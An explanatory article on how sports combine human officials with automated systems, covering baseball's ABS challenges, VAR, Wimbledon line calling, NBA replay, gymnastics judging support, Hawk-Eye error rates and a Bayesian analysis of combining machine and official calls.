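# Human review of automated sports decisions: when a machine or a crowd should confirm a call and when one official should decide

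## Who makes the calls in sport today, and who can change them

Referees, umpires and judges (here called officials) used to decide nearly everything in a contest on the spot and by eye, such as whether the ball was out or a tackle was a foul. Over roughly the past two decades, the big professional sports have added other ways to make or check calls. Some use a tracking system, meaning cameras and software that compute where the ball was. Some have extra officials watch replays, or let players challenge calls. In a few cases the official no longer makes the call. The methods differ from sport to sport, and often between two decisions in the same match.

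A pitch from the 2026 baseball playoffs shows how an umpire makes a call, players challenge it and an automated system overturns it. On 30 September the Philadelphia Phillies led the Atlanta Braves 4–3 in the tenth inning of a game they had to win to stay in the competition. Atlanta had two runners on base and two men out, and Dominic Smith was batting with two strikes against him. A pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate scaled to his height, and a "ball" if it misses. A third strike puts him out. Andrew Painter threw a fastball at the inside edge, and Adam Beck, the umpire behind the plate, called it a ball. Painter and his catcher, J.T. Realmuto, both tapped their heads, which is how a player asks for a review. The stadium screen showed that the pitch had clipped the zone, so the call became strike three and the game ended.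 No postseason game had ended that way before, according to CBS News' *Rookie Andrew Painter joins Alec Bohm as heroes to keep Phillies' season*. The review used the team's last challenge, although Realmuto said afterwards, in Sports Illustrated's *J.T. Realmuto Makes History With Game-Ending ABS Challenge*, that Painter had looked surer of the strike than he was himself.

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top league in North America, brought the automated ball-strike system (ABS) into regular-season games in 2026. Each team starts with two challenges, or formal requests for review, and keeps any that succeed. In the first season, 54% of challenges succeeded, according to The Canadian Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026).

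### Five powers in one pitch

Beck held the power to make the initial call, which stands unless someone acts to change it. Painter and Realmuto held the power to ask for a review. Beck and the Phillies' manager did not, because under the rules in *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's own guide, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, within about two seconds and without help from anyone else. The tracking system supplied the evidence. Its reading also settled the call, and Beck could not overrule it after studying the graphic. The fifth power is really a duty to answer for the result, which means explaining it to the people it hurt, repairing what can still be repaired, and taking the consequences if it was wrong.

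Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, divide the authority among umpire, player and ABS. That division is enough while everything works. When something goes wrong, it becomes visible that one party can hold the evidence while another has the final say or has to answer for the call. This seems to have happened in May, with the same umpire behind the plate. Shea Langeliers of the Athletics challenged a called strike, and Beck announced that the review had confirmed it, but the replay showed the pitch 0.8 inches too low. The Athletics' manager, Mark Kotsay, said in Associated Press' *Athletics get wrong end of an apparent ABS mistake against the Yankees* (2026) that the umpires had only what the system's operator told them through an earpiece, while his own players could see the replay on a tablet in the dugout. Kotsay protested but did not get the lost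 challenge back. If his account is right, the replay was correct but the umpires were given the wrong ruling, and the umpire who had to answer the protest knew less about the pitch than the Athletics did.

Even when a machine makes the final call on a pitch, an umpire decides whether a challenge is allowed. The umpire can refuse one that comes late or with outside help, which is itself a judgement call. In late March, days into the season, an umpire ejected the Minnesota manager, Derek Shelton, after a dispute over a challenge that Shelton thought a Baltimore player had signalled too slowly, according to Associated Press' *Baltimore’s Samuel Basallo makes MLB’s first game-ending robo-ump challenge* (2026).

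### Five arrangements at the end of 2026

Sports hand out these powers in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Current example | Initial call | Who can ask for a review | Evidence | Last word | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | Football: ordinary foul in midfield | Referee | Nobody | What the referee and assistants saw | Referee | Referee |
| Official whose calls a machine can overturn | MLB: balls and strikes | Plate umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher | Tracking system | The system's reading | Umpire on the field; league for the system |
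| Official with advice from video (VAR) | Football: goals, penalties, red cards | Referee | Video official recommends; referee decides whether to review | Match footage | Referee | Referee |
| Automated call, official in charge of the match | Wimbledon line calls; Korean baseball's balls and strikes | Tracking system | At Wimbledon, no player; a review official can alert the umpire | Tracking system | The system's reading, unless it fails | Tournament or league |
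| Panel that votes, or crowd that reports | French Open: a spectator reports a ball out | Line judge (a voting panel makes its own call) | Player or chair umpire | Mark in the clay; the spectator's report | Chair umpire (on a voting panel, the votes) | Chair umpire; tournament |

Even in sports that use many cameras, one official still makes some calls alone. Football's video assistant referee, or VAR, is an official who checks footage and can recommend that the referee review a decision. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the protocol for competitions starting on or after 1 July 2026 limits the VAR mainly to goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity, and adds second yellow cards that were clearly wrong. The referee alone decides an ordinary foul outside the penalty area, unless it might deserve a direct red card.

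Major-league baseball umpires also still judge checked swings, where the batter starts to swing and tries to stop. Later in the same postseason, Game 2 of the World Series ended on one. The plate umpire, Jim Wolf, ruled that Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay had held back. Milwaukee's catcher appealed, and the first-base umpire, James Hoye, ruled that Díaz had swung, which gave Milwaukee a 5–4 win. Heavy's *Historical Footage Shows How Ridiculous Checked Swings Used to Be* notes that the rulebook doesn't define a checked swing, so the appeal replaced one umpire's impression with another's. MLB has tried ABS on checked swings in the minor leagues, but the commissioner, Rob Manfred, has ruled it out for the majors before 2028, according to KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?*.

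In both MLB's challenge system and VAR, a human must make a decision before any technology is used, so a football referee may not wait for the video. Unlike in MLB, neither team can demand a review. Instead, the VAR team checks every possible goal, penalty and red-card incident without being asked. The referee can accept the VAR's word on a matter of fact, such as where a player was standing, and normally goes to a pitchside monitor for a matter of judgement, such as how forceful a tackle was. In either case the referee may keep the initial call, and people continue to disagree about how clear an error must be before the referee changes it.

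In tennis matches with electronic line calling, the system itself calls "out" and "fault", and there are no line judges on the court. Wimbledon adopted it in 2025, and players there can no longer challenge line calls. A chair umpire still runs each match. Each court also has a review official, a qualified umpire who watches the tracking and camera feeds and advises the chair umpire if something unexpected happens, as the tournament's technology director explains in Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point*. That first summer, the tracking was off over part of one court and the chair umpire had the point replayed, as EssentiallySports reports in *Roland Garros Lauded for Making 'Great Decision' That Other Tour Events Should*. Korean professional baseball has used an automated ball-strike system (ABS) for all its ball-strike calls since 2024.

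MLB could have done the same. It tested full ABS in the minor leagues and dropped it, partly because walks went up and games dragged, and partly because players wanted to keep the catcher's skill of receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. The committee that approved the challenge version included six club owners, four players and one umpire, according to MLB (2025). The choice was at least as much about what people wanted from the game as about accuracy. *Ole Miss baseball preparing for new ABS challenge system in 2027* (2026) reports that American college baseball's governing body has also approved experimental use of the challenge system for the 2027 season, with three challenges a team instead of two.

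In 2026, the French Open was the only one of tennis's four Grand Slam tournaments that still used line judges. Infobae's *Roland Garros y la última resistencia del tenis* (2026) reports the organisers' argument that a ball leaves a visible mark on clay, which the chair umpire can inspect. In a tiebreak between Casper Ruud and João Fonseca at that year's tournament, a spectator pointed out that a Fonseca shot had landed out. The chair umpire checked the mark and ruled the ball in, but the electronic reading on television showed it out. It is hard to say which was right. In Hindustan Times' *French Open boss rejects electronic line-calling despite Casper Ruud controversy*, Amélie Mauresmo, the tournament director, defended the human officials, saying that the machine is not fully reliable on clay, but left open what the tournament would do in 2027. The spectator could report the ball out, but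 the umpire did not have to agree. A voting panel, by contrast, makes the decision itself, as when three judges' scorecards determine the result of a boxing match.

### From camera images to a ball position

Hawk-Eye supplies the tracking for both Wimbledon and MLB, using about a dozen cameras around each court or field. Software finds the centre of the ball in each image. A single image gives only a straight line from the camera along which the ball must lie, because a small ball nearby can look the same as a large one far away. A second camera in a known place gives a second line, and the ball is where the two cross.

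In practice the lines never all cross at exactly one point. The textbook method picks the point with the smallest total squared distance to all of them, so that a slight error in one camera has less effect. Repeating this for every frame and joining the points gives a path through space and time.

The ball's path matters because the cameras usually miss the moment of the bounce. Wimbledon's cameras run at 340 frames a second, and a serve at 120 miles an hour travels about 16 centimetres between frames. The system therefore computes the bounce from the path on either side of it. The picture spectators see on the scoreboard is a drawing of the computed result, not a photograph of the ball.

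To make a call, a system compares the ball's measured position with a boundary that people have chosen. MLB's strike zone is an upright rectangle above the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its bottom edge at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%. For a six-foot batter, that is from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. A baseball is a little under three inches across, so a pitch can be a strike with its centre almost an inch and a half outside the edge. The league first tried a zone at the front of the plate, but slow curveballs that nicked the front edge and then landed in the dirt were called strikes. Viewers would not accept those calls, so the league moved the rectangle back. It also has testers measure every player, because an error in a batter's height shifts the top and bottom of his zone even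 if the cameras work well. Small errors can enter at each of these steps, and the margin of doubt is the range of readings within which they could reverse the call.

### Complacency and bias

People who work alongside a machine that is nearly always right can make two mistakes that are easy to confuse. One is automation complacency, which means checking the machine less closely than its reliability warrants. The other is automation bias, which means following the machine's output instead of checking for themselves, including when the output is wrong.

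A hypothetical review official at a tennis tournament with electronic line calling illustrates the difference between complacency and bias. The system has made no visible mistake for nine days, and she has started answering messages between glances at her screens. On the tenth day a camera fails, a ball lands a foot long, and the system makes no call. If she misses the ball because she is looking at her phone, that is complacency. If she sees it land out but tells the chair umpire it must have been in, since the system would otherwise have called it, that is bias. A rule against phones would have prevented the first mistake but not the second, because there she saw the evidence and discounted it.

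Under the first definition, an official who looks away from a machine is complacent only if he monitors it less "than its reliability warrants". In MLB's 2025 spring trial the system failed to track four pitches out of 88,534, or about one in 22,000, so watching every pitch for that fault would be a poor use of anybody's attention. That figure covers only missing readings, not wrong ones, which are harder to notice and probably matter more. Going along with a machine is not always a sign of bias either. When Beck accepted the reading on 30 September, he was following a rule that gave him no choice. His initial call could not have relied on that pitch's reading, because he had to make the call before he saw one. A review official in tennis gets the machine's answer first, which leaves far more room for both complacency and bias.

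### When a second voice helps

A single official decides quickly and is clearly accountable, but sees the play only once, from one angle. Adding a machine or more people is worthwhile if it corrects more calls than it makes wrong, by enough to justify the delay and the added confusion about who is responsible.

How the powers are shared can matter as much as how good the machine is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an umpire gets 90 of 100 close calls right and a tracking system, working alone, would get 95. Automating everything yields 95. Now let the umpire call and the players challenge, and say they contest eight of his ten mistakes along with ten of his correct calls. If the system errs on one contested call in twenty, it corrects 7.6 of the mistakes on average and spoils half a correct call, and the total comes to about 97. The mixed arrangement beats the machine, because the players'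 suspicion is itself information. If they contest only four of the ten mistakes, the total falls to about 93, and full automation would have been better. (All this assumes that the system's errors have nothing to do with the umpire's. If both go wrong on the same awkward pitches, review helps less.)

No such sum includes the fifth power. If the reading on 30 September had been wrong, Atlanta would have lost a playoff game because of a decision that the umpire had not made and could not refuse.

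## Separate what can be measured from what must be judged

A machine can settle a call only if the rule depends on something it can measure. Three questions help identify these calls. Does the rule specify a physical fact, such as where a ball landed? Can anyone measure it before the game moves on? Would competent officials agree on the answer if they saw everything that happened?

A league can test for agreement by showing the complete footage of an incident to ten officials separately, without telling them the referee's decision. If all ten give the same answer, any argument in the stadium came from a poor view, and better cameras would have ended it. If they split six to four, better cameras won't help because the officials have already seen everything, and a machine's call that matched the majority would only be another opinion.

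| Decision | Does the rule name a physical fact? | Can anyone measure it in time? | Would officials who saw everything agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line call (tennis) | Yes: whether the ball touched the line | Yes, during the rally | Nearly always |
| Offside position (football) | Yes: where the players and the ball were at the moment of the pass | Usually, with a short wait | Nearly always |
| Interference by an offside player | Only in part: touching the ball is a fact, hampering an opponent is a judgement | The touch, yes | Often not |
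| Foul | Only in part: contact is a fact, carelessness is a judgement | The contact, sometimes | On the obvious ones |
| Handball | Only in part: the touch is a fact, the reason for the arm's position is a judgement | The touch, usually | Often not |
| Hindrance (tennis) | Only in part: the noise or gesture is a fact, its effect on the opponent is a judgement | The noise or gesture, on replay | Often not |

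Several of these decisions have a measurable part and a judged part, and it helps to separate them. Suppose an attacker stands a metre offside in front of the goalkeeper while a teammate shoots, and never touches the ball. A tracking system can measure the distance. But under football's Laws of the Game, the attacker has committed an offence only if he interfered, for instance by clearly blocking the goalkeeper's view, and the referee has to judge that. *SoccerRef-Agents* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that offside technology gives precise positions but cannot judge a subjective foul or a player's intent.

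Lawmakers can also rewrite a rule so that a decision depends on something measurable instead of a judgement. When a defender's arm touches the ball, the referee has to judge whether the defender meant it, or whether the arm made his body "unnaturally bigger". But an attacker who scores directly with his hand commits an offence even if it was an accident, so officials only have to establish that he touched the ball. This is much easier, but it also penalises players who did nothing wrong.

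### Seven years to draw a rectangle

Even when a rule depends only on measurement, somebody has to decide what to measure. In offside, people decided that an attacker's arms don't count. Baseball's strike zone is probably the best-documented case, because Wang, Kamino and colleagues interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans for *Inside Baseball* (2026) and collected the versions of the zone that MLB had tried since 2019.

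The rulebook strike zone is the three-dimensional space over all of home plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured as he stands ready to swing. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of that space. The ABS zone is a flat rectangle as wide as the plate, with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's standing height. Crouching therefore lowers the top of a batter's rulebook zone but doesn't change his ABS zone.

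MLB started with the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone, which it tested in 2019. Players complained about dropping curveballs, which were later also a reason against placing the zone at the front of the plate. Under the rulebook, such a pitch is a strike if it clips the zone, but umpires usually called it a ball. One executive told Wang and colleagues that, according to umpires, if they called one a strike, the dugouts would go crazy and nobody would believe it.

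The league adopted a flat strike zone in 2021 and moved it to the midpoint of the plate in 2023. The plate is 17 inches deep, so a pitch falling at ten degrees drops another inch and a half between the front edge and the middle. That is enough for a pitch that nicks the zone at the front to miss it at the midpoint.

These curveballs would pass all three parts of the sorting test, yet umpires agreed on a call that differed from the rulebook. MLB had to pick one, and it chose the rule people were used to over the written one.

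The other dimensions were chosen for different reasons. In 2023 the league tried a zone based on the batter's stance, from the bend of his back knee to eight inches above the midpoint of his hips. It went back to a zone based on standing height because of worries about reliable data. One problem was that the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, where the rulebook puts the top of the zone.

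MLB arrived at the percentages by trying to make the game livelier. It set the top of the strike zone at 56% of the batter's height in 2021 and 51% in 2022, a difference of 3.6 inches for a six-foot batter, more than the width of a ball. It hoped a smaller zone would mean fewer strikeouts and more balls in play, but walks went up instead. The final setting cut strikeouts slightly in testing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the technology becomes the rule more than it approximates it, and that calling ABS "accurate" raises the question of what it is being compared with. That seems right about the shape of the zone, but the system can still make mistakes. Once the league has fixed the rectangle, a ball either touches it or doesn't, and the system can mismeasure the pitch (the next section covers by how much). The explanations for each change also come mostly from league executives, and Wang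 and colleagues interviewed no players or umpires.

The new zone also makes the 2026 season harder to study. Lee and colleagues warn that because it arrived together with the challenge system, either could be the cause of a change in how umpires call pitches.

A league doesn't have to automate a call just because it passes the test. In a 2024 MLB survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires to make every call and only 8% wanted full automation. Fans were more open to full automation, but more of them still chose umpires alone (30%) than full automation (23%).

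### A person picks the frame, software does the rest

In basketball, a defender may block a shot on its way up. If he touches it on its way down towards the basket, that is goaltending, and the shot counts as if it had gone in. The NBA introduced a tool for reviewing these plays, and similar interference at the basket, at the start of the 2025–26 season. An official in the league's replay centre in New Jersey picks the video frame in which the player touched the ball. Software then uses tracking data to compute whether the ball was rising or falling at that instant, whether it had already hit the backboard, and whether it was inside the imaginary cylinder above the rim. According to the sports site Defector, the league used the tool for just over 80 reviews across more than 1,230 games in its first season.

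This division of labour makes sense because optical tracking follows a ball in flight well but detects individual touches poorly. However, any mistake the person makes carries over into the software's result. Near the top of a shot's arc, a shift of one frame can change the result from a rising ball to a falling one, and the computation will look equally precise either way.

For three-point shots, the NBA leaves the decision to a person. The system combines images from the arena's tracking cameras into a three-dimensional picture of the shooter's foot on the floor. The replay official treats this picture as one more camera angle and decides whether the foot was on the line.

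Speed is the harder problem. Who last touched a ball before it went out of bounds is a physical fact, but replay officials need 40 seconds on average to be sure, which is too long to stop a live game and change the call. The NBA is aiming for about half a second, partly by putting a sensor inside the ball. It tried the ball in selected preseason games without telling anyone which ones, and found no sign that players could tell the difference. Its development league will use the ball throughout 2026–27, and NBA games could follow in 2027 or 2028.

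In March 2026 the NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, said an automated system would take the "so-called objective calls" away from referees altogether. The referees who spoke to Defector all supported using better technology to correct mistakes, but were less enthusiastic about letting it make the initial call. Zach Zarba, who is in his 24th season, worried about how that would affect the flow of the game. He was less worried about a wrist device that referees tested, which buzzes or shows a message when the replay centre spots an error.

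### Wimbledon's two kinds of call

Wimbledon went further than the NBA has so far by fully automating line calls. For 2026, it also introduced video review for certain judgement calls by the chair umpire, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Players on six show courts could request unlimited reviews of these calls, including "not-up" (the ball bounced twice before the player reached it), "touch" (the ball brushed a player's body or racket) and hindrance, but they still could not challenge an electronic line call. They could request a review after a call that ended the point or by stopping play at once. For hindrance, they could also wait until the point was over.

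The organisers describe all of these as judgement calls, but some are questions of physical fact. Whether a ball bounced twice is as much a physical fact as whether it landed out. The chair umpire has to call a double bounce by eye, but a slow replay will often settle it.

Hindrance, by contrast, requires judgment even with video. At Indian Wells in March, Jack Draper made an arm gesture during a point against Daniil Medvedev, and play went on. After a video review, the umpire decided that the gesture had distracted Medvedev, and Draper lost the point, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*. The replay gave the umpire a better view of the gesture, but the umpire still had to judge its effect on Medvedev because the video could not show what he was thinking.

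### What AI models do with fouls

Tracking systems compute positions. In April 2026, two research teams tested whether general AI models that answer questions about video could handle the part of a decision that requires judgment.

*RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 925 clips from 11 sports, including football, ice hockey and water polo. About 30 certified referees labelled the clips, with a second referee checking each label and a senior one resolving disagreements. Each clip has seven multiple-choice questions, 6,475 in all, about whether there was a foul, what type it was, why it was a foul, what the penalty should be and why, who was involved, and when it happened. Random guessing would get about 26% right.

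The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, scored 61.1%, compared with 60.6% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 54.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Doubao correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about whether there was a foul and 76.8% of those about who was involved, but only about half of those that asked for the reason or the moment.

The 92.5% is less impressive than it looks because the main set consists of incidents that referees had labelled, so a model that called a foul on every clip would do very well on that question. Xu and colleagues therefore tested two models on clips without fouls, 20 for each sport. Gemini-3-Flash wrongly reported a foul in 38% of them. When the question asked for the type of foul, with "no foul" among the options, it was wrong on 64% of these clips, and on 77% when the wording hinted at an offence. In one case, after an ordinary body check, it reported a penalty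 signal that the referee had not given.

Sound made a large difference. With the audio switched on, Gemini-3-Flash rose from 60.6% to 76.5%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that refereeing depends on hearing as well as sight, which may be partly true, since a whistle or the smack of a collision does carry information. But they had found their clips in the first place by searching the broadcast commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty". With the sound on, the model could often simply listen to the commentator. (They acknowledge that commentary and referees' gestures can offer such shortcuts.)

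Meng and colleagues tested AI models on football only. They gathered 1,218 written questions from referee exams, along with 600 video clips of incidents chosen because they were controversial. For each clip, a model had to choose between no offence, an ordinary offence, a yellow card and a red card, so guessing would score 25%. Their own system divides the work among several AI models. One describes the clip in words, others look up the relevant pages of the Laws of the Game and similar incidents in a file of 184 past cases, and a final model decides.

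The system got 79.6% of the written questions right and 40.2% of the clips. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model working without the lookups, got 77.8% and 37.7%. Scores on the written questions and the clips aren't strictly comparable, because some written questions had only two or three options, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that knowing the rules isn't the main difficulty. When Meng and colleagues removed the part that consults the rulebook, the score on the clips rose to 42.5%, though the difference is only 14 clips and could easily be luck.

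It is harder to say how bad 40% is. The clips were controversial by design, so competent referees might well disagree about them, and the "correct" answer would then be partly the labeller's opinion. A panel of good referees might also score far below 100%. Neither paper's main results include a score for human referees on the same clips, which would be the most useful comparison. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. On this evidence, a model might be useful for finding incidents that a person should look at, provided that somebody also counts the false alarms, but it would be a poor choice for deciding on the card.

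### Gymnastics: the machine measures, the judges score

Gymnastics has tried to give the measurable part of judging to a machine. A gymnast's score combines difficulty, which depends on the moves the judges recognise, with execution, which depends on how well the gymnast performs them. The Judging Support System, built by Fujitsu with the sport's international federation (FIG, now World Gymnastics), helps mainly with recognising the moves.

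According to FIG's *AI Description*, a trained model in the Judging Support System (JSS) first finds the gymnast's joints in the camera images. Programmed rules based on the sport's Code of Points then use the movement of those joints to identify the move she performed. OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026) explains that four cameras per apparatus supply the images and that the system calculates quantities such as hip and knee angles.

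FIG has gradually widened its use of the Judging Support System. At the 2023 World Championships, officials used it only on appeal and only for difficulty, according to *Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2023). For the 2025 championships in Jakarta, FIG's men's technical committee planned to use it more widely to support the difficulty judges. In Rotterdam in October 2026, the officials in charge of each discipline could see its analysis on all ten apparatus, while human judges kept final responsibility for scores, according to Dir.bg's *AI влиза сериозно в гимнастиката, за да ограничи субективните съдийски оценки*.

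Several gymnasts in Rotterdam felt that the machine had done more than support the judges. Harry Hepworth of Britain said that he bent his legs on a vault to prepare for a safe landing, that the system detected a tuck, and that the downgrade took four tenths of a point off his score. Carlos Yulo, an Olympic champion, lost the same amount on the same vault. Bermudez relays both complaints in *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics*, along with a remark by Willem Standaert, a business-school professor, that a human judge sees a straight leg where the system measures 179 degrees. Judges formally made these decisions, but from outside it is hard to tell whether the measurement confirmed what they had seen or replaced it.

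Ellie Black of Canada raised the most useful objection. She attempted a vault with her body straight, which gymnasts call a layout, but the judges credited her with a pike, where the body bends at the hips. This lowered her score by 0.6 points in both qualifying and the final. In EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal*, she said a similar vault had counted as a layout at the 2024 Olympics, and that judges now used the Fujitsu system to measure the hips.

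She complained that the judges should have credited the harder vault and deducted for form, because a slightly bent layout is still a layout. She didn't claim that the angle was wrong. The cameras would measure the same hip angle under either rule, but only people can decide whether a few degrees of bend make it a different vault or the same vault with poor form.

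## Work out how much doubt the machine's reading leaves

When a tracking system puts a tennis ball 2 mm out, the ball may have landed in. The chance of that depends on how large the system's errors usually are and whether they tend to go in one direction. Hawk-Eye's maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm in tennis. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure and treats Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth. That is reasonable for comparing thousands of human calls, but it doesn't help with one ball 2 mm from the edge. *An Ensemble of Long Short‐Term Memory Models*, a study of how players moved at the 2024 Australian Open, gives a lower average of 2.6 mm, also citing the maker.

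Major League Baseball has said its Hawk-Eye system is typically off by about a sixth of an inch, or 4 mm. The pitch to Shea Langeliers in May missed the strike zone by nearly five times that, so an operator's mistake is a more likely explanation for the wrong ruling than a bad measurement.

An average also doesn't show how often large errors happen. A system that is off by 3.6 mm every time has the same average error as one that is off by 1 mm nine times out of ten and by 27 mm the other time, but a player would much prefer the first.

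### How often is the reading badly wrong?

Two sociologists at Cardiff University tried to fill this gap in 2008. Collins and Evans, in *You cannot be serious!*, assumed that Hawk-Eye's errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which small errors are common and large ones increasingly rare. Statisticians describe the width of the curve by its standard deviation. About 68% of errors are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95% are smaller than two. On a normal curve the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, so an average of 3.6 mm implies a standard deviation of 4.5 mm. One reading in 20 would then be off by more than about 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. (Most of those errors wouldn't change a call, because the ball lands far from the line or the error pushes it further to the correct side.)

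Hawk-Eye's inventors objected that their system's errors don't follow that pattern, according to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?* The Cardiff pair answered, in effect, that they couldn't use any other pattern until the company disclosed more of its mathematics.

Tennis's own accuracy test offers a rough check on this argument. The International Tennis Federation's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) requires testers to fire balls from a cannon at five or more places on the court, with at least ten bounces at each, and to measure the true landing points to the nearest millimetre with high-speed video. A system can earn a Gold classification, meant for Grand Slams and the main tours, only if its average error on any line is no more than 5 mm and no single error exceeds 10 mm.

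If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.6% of bounces would break the 10 mm limit. A test of 50 bounces would include at least one such error about three times in four, so the system would usually fail. But Hawk-Eye holds a Gold classification, so either its large errors are rarer than a normal distribution implies or its average error on test shots is well below 3.6 mm. With an average of 2.6 mm and normally distributed errors, it would fail about one test in ten. The company seems to have had a point, but this evidence is indirect, and a cannon a few metres from the line produces more uniform shots than a match does.

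The test is much less informative about the closest balls. The rules require 100% correct calls "with a tolerance of ± 5 mm". The ITF told Collins and Evans that a system can therefore still pass if it reads a ball that landed 4 mm out as 2 mm in. It also told them that a full evaluation at the time used about 100 bounces, of which roughly a tenth landed within 5 mm of the edge. So a system could get several of the hardest calls wrong and still meet the 100% requirement.

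Lower classifications allow far more doubt. The ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) describes Silver systems as intended for second-tier international events. They need to get only 80% of calls right when the ball lands within 25 mm of the edge. Players hear the same sort of recorded voice call "out" at these events and at a Grand Slam, but the odds that the call is right are quite different.

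### Errors that all lean the same way

The bell curve describes random errors, which differ from one bounce to the next, but not systematic errors, which repeat. If somebody knocks a camera and the software doesn't detect the change, the system might place every ball on one sideline 3 mm too far out, and averaging the readings won't reveal the error. Finding and correcting it requires calibration, which means comparing the system's readings with a more trustworthy measurement.

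Under the ITF's procedure for checking Gold systems at tournaments, a review official picks the locations and the operators compare 30 bounces with high-speed video. The operators add the average error in millimetres, the number of errors above 10 mm and the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance. They then multiply the total by ten and divide by the square root of the number of bounces. The system passes if the score is below 10. Otherwise, they test a fourth location and recalculate the score.

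Under this formula, a system can pass by being tested on more bounces, without becoming more accurate. A system with an average error of 6 mm, no error above 10 mm and no wrong calls beyond the tolerance scores 11 after 30 bounces, which is too high. After ten more bounces just like the others, it scores 9.5 and passes, although its average error is still worse than the 5 mm that the classification rules allow on a line. Dividing by the square root of the number of bounces makes sense for the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks as the sample grows, but not for the average itself.

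People make systematic errors too. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a Rafael Nadal shot out, and Roger Federer also saw it as out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm. The company later argued that a fast ball can brush the line and skid along the ground, so that the eye follows it to a point beyond the line. It admitted that it couldn't prove the reading and said only that 1 mm in was likely. Under the Cardiff assumptions, there was about a 59% chance that the ball was in.

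Earlier that year in Dubai, Hawk-Eye called a ball in, and Nadal complained that its mark was plainly outside the line. His opponent, Mikhail Youzhny, agreed that the ball looked out. But a mark can mislead, according to the ITF's rules. On a hard court like Dubai's, the ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark until some time after it first lands, so the mark can be smaller than the area the ball touched. On clay, the mark can be larger than that area, because the ball pushes particles into others that it never touched.

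A mark on clay can therefore make a ball that was out look in. That might explain the disputed Fonseca shot at the 2026 French Open, though nobody has shown that it does. The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four Gold systems for clay, including Hawk-Eye, so the tournament doubts machines on that surface more than the federation does.

### What the picture leaves out

Collins and Evans cared more about how broadcasters show the errors than about the errors themselves. The animation of a ball landing on a crisp white line looks like a recording of the bounce. Viewers see a definite answer, with no sign that a ball 1 mm in is a much less certain case than one 50 mm in. Nobody could locate the edge of a painted line on grass to a millimetre, and the fuzz on a tennis ball makes its edge inexact too.

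One proposal is to draw a circle of likely error around the ball or print a confidence level beside it, along with a "health warning" that the picture is a simulation. Officials could replay the point or apply a fixed rule when confidence fell below a certain level.

In Lippe and Kerschbaumer's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008), Hawk-Eye's founder, Paul Hawkins, called the questioning of its accuracy "simply poor journalism", but accepted that the system didn't get every call right. He pointed out that even the high-speed video used in testing involves some judgement about when the ball first touches the ground, so no system could have zero error. Stuart Miller of the ITF agreed that every measuring device has errors, but wasn't convinced that tennis was the place to teach the public about them.

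Hawkins has since described a practice that supports the critics. He said on the cricket show *The Analyst* in 2024, as Wisden reported, that when a tennis reading comes out at 0 mm, which counts as in, the graphic shifts the bounce mark so that viewers see the ball 1 mm in. He called this a presentation matter that keeps the call from becoming a talking point. It doesn't change any decision, but it deliberately makes the picture clearer than the measurement on the closest balls.

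A badminton project whose developers have published their data shows what more openness might look like. *Automatic Shuttlecock Fall Detection System in or out of a Court* reports that its software gets only 62% of decisions right by itself, and a human operator confirms every decision before it counts. The software has to find the shuttlecock, follow it, pick the frame in which it lands, find the line, outline the cork and then decide. If each step worked 92% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only about 61% of the time. The developers note that other companies don't share their data, so it would be unfair to treat the gap between the published figures as the real gap between this system and its rivals.

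### Does the official's call add anything?

If the machine is uncertain, it seems wasteful to ignore the official who watched the ball land. We can work out how much that official's call should count using Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the machine's and the official's errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4.5 mm and 20 mm respectively. Neither is biased towards "in" or "out", their errors are independent, and before anyone looks, the ball is equally likely to have landed at any point near the edge. The machine measures the ball as 2 mm out, but the official called it "in".

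Given only the machine's reading, the ball's true position follows a normal curve with its middle 2 mm out and a standard deviation of 4.5 mm. The edge of the line is 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44 standard deviations from the middle, and 67% of the curve lies on the "out" side of that edge. So the probability that the ball was out is 0.67, or odds of about 2.05 to 1.

Bayes' rule then says:

new odds of "out" = old odds × (chance of hearing "in" if the ball was out ÷ chance of hearing "in" if it was in)

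Those two chances depend on how far from the edge the ball landed. If it was 2 mm out, this official would still say "in" 46% of the time, and if it was 10 mm out, 31% of the time. Averaged over all the positions consistent with the machine's reading, weighted by likelihood, the chance that the official says "in" is 41% if the ball was out and 56% if it was in. The new odds that the ball was out are therefore 2.05 × 0.41 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60.

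The official's disagreement has moved the probability from 0.67 to 0.60. That's something, but the ball was still more likely out than in.

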